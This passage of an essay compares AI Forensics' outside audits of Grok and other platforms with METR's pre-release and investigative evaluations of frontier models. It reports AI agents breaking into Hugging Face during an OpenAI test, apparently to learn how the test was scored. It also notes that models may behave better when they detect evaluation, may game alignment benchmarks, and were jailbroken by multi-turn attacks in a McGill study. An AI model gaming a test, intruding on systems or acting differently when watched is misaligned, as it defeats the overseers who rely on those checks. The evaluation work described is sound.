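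The improvement was also partial. On 20 January, AI Forensics reported that Grok's website and app could still make sexualised images of real people, and it passed images suspected to show minors to the French authorities. In June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on the site, including at least one of an American politician, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

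Accounts of the scandal credit different investigators. Dawn writes that the Reuters count prompted the January restrictions, while the German site netzpolitik.org says AI Forensics' data helped uncover the affair. Grok was posting the images publicly, so neither had much to uncover, and the French investigation began three days before AI Forensics published. The Commission had asked X about Grok as early as 19 September 2025, according to the text of its announcement in IT-Online. By mid-January X was facing several governments at once, and no public evidence shows which of them mattered most. AI Forensics measured the problem early, examined Grok's website with Wired, and checked whether X's fix worked. The check may be the most valuable of these, because journalists and politicians often lose interest once a company announces a fix.

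The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announces an investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. AI Forensics had called for one six days earlier, but by then the Commission had already ordered X to preserve the documents. The case was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle wrote that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. The investigation covers only Grok's use within X. In January, AI Forensics pointed out that the DSA did not apply to Grok's separate website and app, where the more explicit images were.

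The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make a clothed person appear undressed, may help there. It took effect under the AI Act on 2 December 2026. AI Forensics deserves little credit for the ban, because its January recommendations didn't include one. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it hadn't yet enforced the existing ones against X.

### What regulators ask of AI Forensics

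AI Forensics brings most of its findings to regulators unprompted, but regulators also ask it for work, as Faddoul told Ströbele Romero in a 2026 interview, *We can have retaliation against us*. Regulators pay for some of this work under contract and get the rest free. The group accepts unpaid requests because they fit its mission, but it can't afford to do so routinely. Much of the available EU funding is for three-year projects by groups of ten or more organisations, which doesn't suit work like the Grok report, done within days of a scandal breaking.

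After the group hands over evidence, the Commission confirms receipt and tells it nothing more. Faddoul doesn't object, and thinks that knowing less about the cases protects his staff. But it didn't protect them when the Commission fined X.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. It objected to X's sale of blue checkmarks, which had once marked accounts with a confirmed identity, and to X's treatment of researchers who asked for data. It also faulted the advert archive that AI Forensics had criticised in 2024. Fabbri explains that users of the archive had to choose a single country and a single advertiser, then wait three minutes and 20 seconds for each report, even an empty one. The Commission based its case on outside studies, expert interviews, its own tests and X's replies.

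The Commission's decision was marked "sensitive" and carried instructions to shred copies. It appeared online on 28 January 2026, and Faddoul says it named AI Forensics without redaction. He blames the US Department of Justice for leaking "the whole investigative file". Other accounts contradict him on who released the material and what was released. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers*, report that the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee obtained the document by subpoena and published it. The document was the 183-page decision, which Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe as "inconsistently redacted". The Commission's underlying evidence stayed private.

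Faddoul had reason to worry. After the fine, Musk had threatened to respond "against the individuals who took this action against me". Two weeks later, the US announced visa restrictions on a former European commissioner and four disinformation researchers. X had also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 for collecting data from the site. A court dismissed that case, but X's appeal was still pending in January 2026. In the interview, Faddoul mentions no lawsuit or sanction against AI Forensics, but he says the Commission offers no help if one comes.

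He wants legal protection (a "safe harbour") for people who do research in the public interest, and institutional support when foreign actors attack them. A European law could shield researchers from lawsuits in European courts over scraping, which X's terms forbid, but it couldn't stop an American subpoena or visa ban. Keeping researchers' names out of decisions would reduce their exposure more directly, but only partly, because a company accused of breaking the law has a right to examine the evidence against it, and sometimes to know who produced it.

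### The censorship charge

The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026) accuses the Commission of gaining enough control over online speech worldwide to "comprehensively suppress narratives that threaten the European Commission's power". Musk called the outcry over Grok an "excuse for censorship". *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to have the fine annulled, and that a Commission spokesman replied that the EU was enforcing its laws "objectively, transparently and with a solid case".

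The charge doesn't fit the X fine well. None of the three violations concerns what people may post, and fixing two of them would make more information public. X has also moved some way towards compliance by proposing corrective measures while its court challenge continued. The Commission accepted them in July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The charge doesn't fit the Grok case much better, since stopping a chatbot from making images that undress strangers doesn't suppress political opinion.

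The Meta adverts are a harder case because AI Forensics wanted Meta to take down adverts that criticised Germany's government or opposed Ukraine's membership of the EU, views that many Europeans sincerely hold. The best defence of removing them is that they came from a covert Russian operation and lacked the labels that Meta requires of every political advertiser. The team also found the network by looking for duplicated text, a method that works regardless of the political views expressed. Still, "systemic risk" is a broad term. Faddoul himself says the DSA leaves "a lot of room for interpretation" and that politics shapes the Commission's enforcement priorities, with climate disinformation now near the bottom.

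### Who pays for the audits?

The first Grok report lists core grants from Open Society Foundations, Luminate and Limelight. These grants fund the whole organisation, so AI Forensics can choose its own targets, although it still has to choose work that will persuade its funders to renew the grants. No available evidence shows that a funder changed a finding.

Contracts with regulators are a more direct worry, because a group that depends on them may study what the regulator already wants to prove and may hold back from criticizing the regulator. Faddoul's interview is some evidence against the second danger, since he accuses EU leaders of letting geopolitics influence cases where they claim strict enforcement.

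Outsiders can also check the results. The New York Times, with different funding and software, found almost the same share of sexualised images of women as AI Forensics did. Such agreement is a better reason to trust a figure than the funder's independence. But it doesn't show which companies and harms an auditor passed over, and a funder's influence would be hardest to see in those choices. AI Forensics already names the foundations that fund it in its reports, and it could also say whether a regulator had asked for the work.

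## How this compares with safety testing of frontier models

AI Forensics can test TikTok or Grok without asking permission, because the public already uses them. Frontier safety evaluators test the most capable AI models for catastrophic risks. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer didn't intend. They often need to test a model before its release, or one that its developer will never release, so they usually depend on the developer for access.

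METR, an American non-profit, publishes the most detail about its terms. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models before release, and Apollo Research focuses on whether models deceive people. Access on this scale is rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators have only the same access as ordinary users. A few get that access early, and some government institutes have also seen models' written reasoning and companies' internal documents.

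### What METR does

METR's test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 was a fairly typical pre-release evaluation. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave it API access for ten business days, and METR ran five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own AI research, because more capable models might then arrive before anyone had safeguards for them. It did not test whether the model was misaligned. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

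METR also reviews the reports in which developers argue that their models are safe enough, and sometimes disagrees with them. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) wrote in May that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

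The table compares this work with AI Forensics' audits.

| | AI Forensics | METR's work with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants access? | Usually nobody | The developer |
| When does testing happen? | After release | Often before release, or on internal models |
| What does it measure? | Harm visible in use | Dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour |
| Who receives the results? | Journalists, regulators and the public | The developer first, then the public |
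| Who can block publication? | The company has no say, though it can sue | The developer can remove non-public information |
| What forces a remedy? | Press coverage, and DSA fines if the Commission acts | Mostly the developer's own policies and public pressure |

Some safety testing is also done from outside. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, three of which METR did with no company involvement. All three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts access and free usage from developers.

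In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues call auditors "internal" if they have a contractual relationship with the company and "external" if they don't. By that definition, METR is an internal auditor when it works under an agreement with Anthropic, even an unpaid one. The label emphasizes who sets the terms, though it sounds unfair. External auditors struggle to get information, and companies may retaliate against them or attack their methods. Birhane and colleagues also found that only some audits lead to accountability.

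The last row of the table matters most for AI Forensics' theory of change, which relies on regulators who can force a company to act. METR can't enforce the AI Act's duties on developers. If a developer disagrees with it, METR can say so publicly and try to persuade the developer.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. OpenAI then invited METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, is the best available example of what outside investigators can achieve with a company's permission.

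Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

Hugging Face could observe the intrusion on its own systems, but METR could use the reasoning records to investigate the motive. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored, not at stealing the answers. It also estimated that about 700 agents took part. Roughly 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended for production and that auditors could not have reached through sock puppet accounts.

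METR could also check, up to a point, whether OpenAI had handed over enough. At first it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted the gaps in its draft reports, and OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied more. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and estimated from the results that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Agosti's team had used similar logic when it compared YouTube's API with what appeared on users' screens. But both of METR's sets of data came from OpenAI, so the check was better at catching careless omissions than deliberate ones.

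The scope was narrow. OpenAI set the dates, which left out related incidents before and after the attack. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. None covered how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes would. METR had recently proposed investigations that would cover some of this. According to The Decoder, investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures addressed the cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In this case it had six days and mostly covered the factual half of what it had proposed to investigate.

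METR couldn't run its own experiments on the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. METR found errors in this analysis, expects that there are more, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. METR says it could not have done the work in the time without AI help. That is probably true, but relying on this help makes the account of motive less certain than a reader might assume from the number of transcripts.

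OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to describe the terms, and it reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the text notes. The private version contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.

In a footnote, METR says it worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. AI Forensics doesn't rely on invitations from the companies it studies, so it doesn't face the same pressure from them, although it may face similar pressure from regulators that pay for its work.

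### Access on the developer's terms

Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The argument for this arrangement is that some safety evidence can't be made public because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can examine that evidence and publish a reasoned conclusion, so the public learns more than it would from the company alone.

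The weakness became visible three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. This may be a good reason, and METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. But readers have to trust METR's judgment because they can't repeat its analysis, whereas the New York Times could make its own count of Grok's images.

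How much trust METR deserves is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is decent evidence that it doesn't just approve what it is shown. But this doesn't resolve the objection about authority, because even an honest evaluator can have no way to make a company change course.

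### The product people actually use

A pre-release test through an API can also miss what happens in the finished product. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested this at McGill University in Canada, using the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, and the APIs of the first three. A language model played a determined user who began with a harmless question and worked over several turns towards a harmful request, such as one for advice on hurting oneself. A second model scored the answers. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot gave convincing, specific help.

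The researchers made 60 attacks on each of the seven systems, and 35% of the 420 attacks succeeded. They got harmful help from ChatGPT in 62% of attacks through its API, but in only 38% through its consumer app. For Gemini, the figures were 62% through the API and 67% through the app, a difference of about three attacks out of 60 that could easily be chance.

The ChatGPT gap is too large to dismiss in the same way, but its cause is unclear. The app mostly served a smaller model than the one the researchers tested through the API, and sometimes a stronger one, so the lower rate could come from extra filters, the different model or both. The team also reached the APIs through a reseller, which might have affected the results. This uncertainty matters less to a regulator than to a scientist, because testing only the API would have given the wrong figure for the app whatever the cause. Steel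 and colleagues also cite an audit by Kirgis and colleagues that compared the same model through the app and the API and found large differences. AI Forensics had found such a difference in 2024, when Gemini's website blocked election questions and its API did not.

METR's use of an API makes sense for finding out the most a model can do. That kind of test should involve as few filters as possible, since filters can fail and someone who stole the model could remove them. An evaluator who wants to know what a teenager will get from an app should test the app. The McGill figures don't measure that directly either, because most teenagers don't attack a chatbot the way the researchers' program did.

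Products also keep changing after evaluators have finished testing them. In a policy memo on the same audit, Steel and colleagues report that after one Gemini update, the overall failure rate stayed about the same, but some harms became easier to elicit and others harder. Outsiders can repeat their tests after every update, but they can't see unreleased models, a company's internal use of AI, or the reasoning records that METR relied on at OpenAI.

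Both approaches also have trouble with systems that behave differently when tested. A model may behave better when it detects an evaluation, and a platform that detects a sock puppet account may show it different content from what real users see.

### How much access is enough?

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model prompts and read the answers. With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers set during training). Grey-box access lies in between and might include the model's reasoning records.

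Black-box tests are much better at proving that a fault exists than that one is absent. An auditor can show that Copilot answered an election question wrongly without seeing its weights, but a thousand safe answers don't rule out a dangerous one to some other prompt. This explains much of the difference between the two fields. AI Forensics mostly tries to show that a harm is happening and how often, while a frontier evaluator often has to judge a developer's claim that something won't happen.

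Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such claims. They treat the first level as the peak of current practice and count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the earliest examples. At the second level, auditors would see more internal information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. To protect secrets, auditors might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have expertise in audits but also stand to benefit from demand for them.

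Deeper access also won't help much if nobody knows what to measure. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, makes this objection in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish results on alignment benchmarks, but the models may simply have learned to do well on them during training. She therefore worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. AI Forensics has an easier task, since it mostly counts things that anyone can look at.

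### Combining the two

Brundage and colleagues propose a single system of audits covering intimate images made without consent, large-scale disinformation, emotional dependence on chatbots and loss of control over AI. These audits would cover much of what AI Forensics studies as well as what METR does. Auditors would attach conditions to their findings, treat the findings as expired if the product changed too much, and use automated tests to watch for changes. Much of that monitoring needs no special access. AI Forensics did a small version of it by hand in its second round of Copilot tests in 2024.

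Frontier evaluations are mostly voluntary. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is not a legal duty. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, and insurers to offer audited companies better terms. They would leave most of the auditing to private organisations, supervised by a body that could withdraw their accreditation.

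A legal duty would stop developers from declining an audit, but it wouldn't make the auditor independent. Birhane and colleagues count even the DSA's mandatory "independent auditors" as internal. Companies usually choose and pay such auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as a warning about auditors that depend on a few large clients. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so the danger would be at least as great. METR avoids this danger by refusing payment, but unpaid work is hard to expand to every developer and major release. Birhane and colleagues mention another option, which is for governments to select and pay the auditors.

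Legal protection would be the most useful change for outsiders. Like AI Forensics, Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for good-faith safety research and auditing. Theirs would protect only auditors who follow established best practices. Some condition is reasonable, since otherwise anyone who broke into a system could claim to be a researcher. But scraping and using sock puppet accounts often break a company's terms. If "best practice" came to mean getting the company's consent first, the safe harbour would protect METR, which hardly needs it, and exclude AI Forensics.
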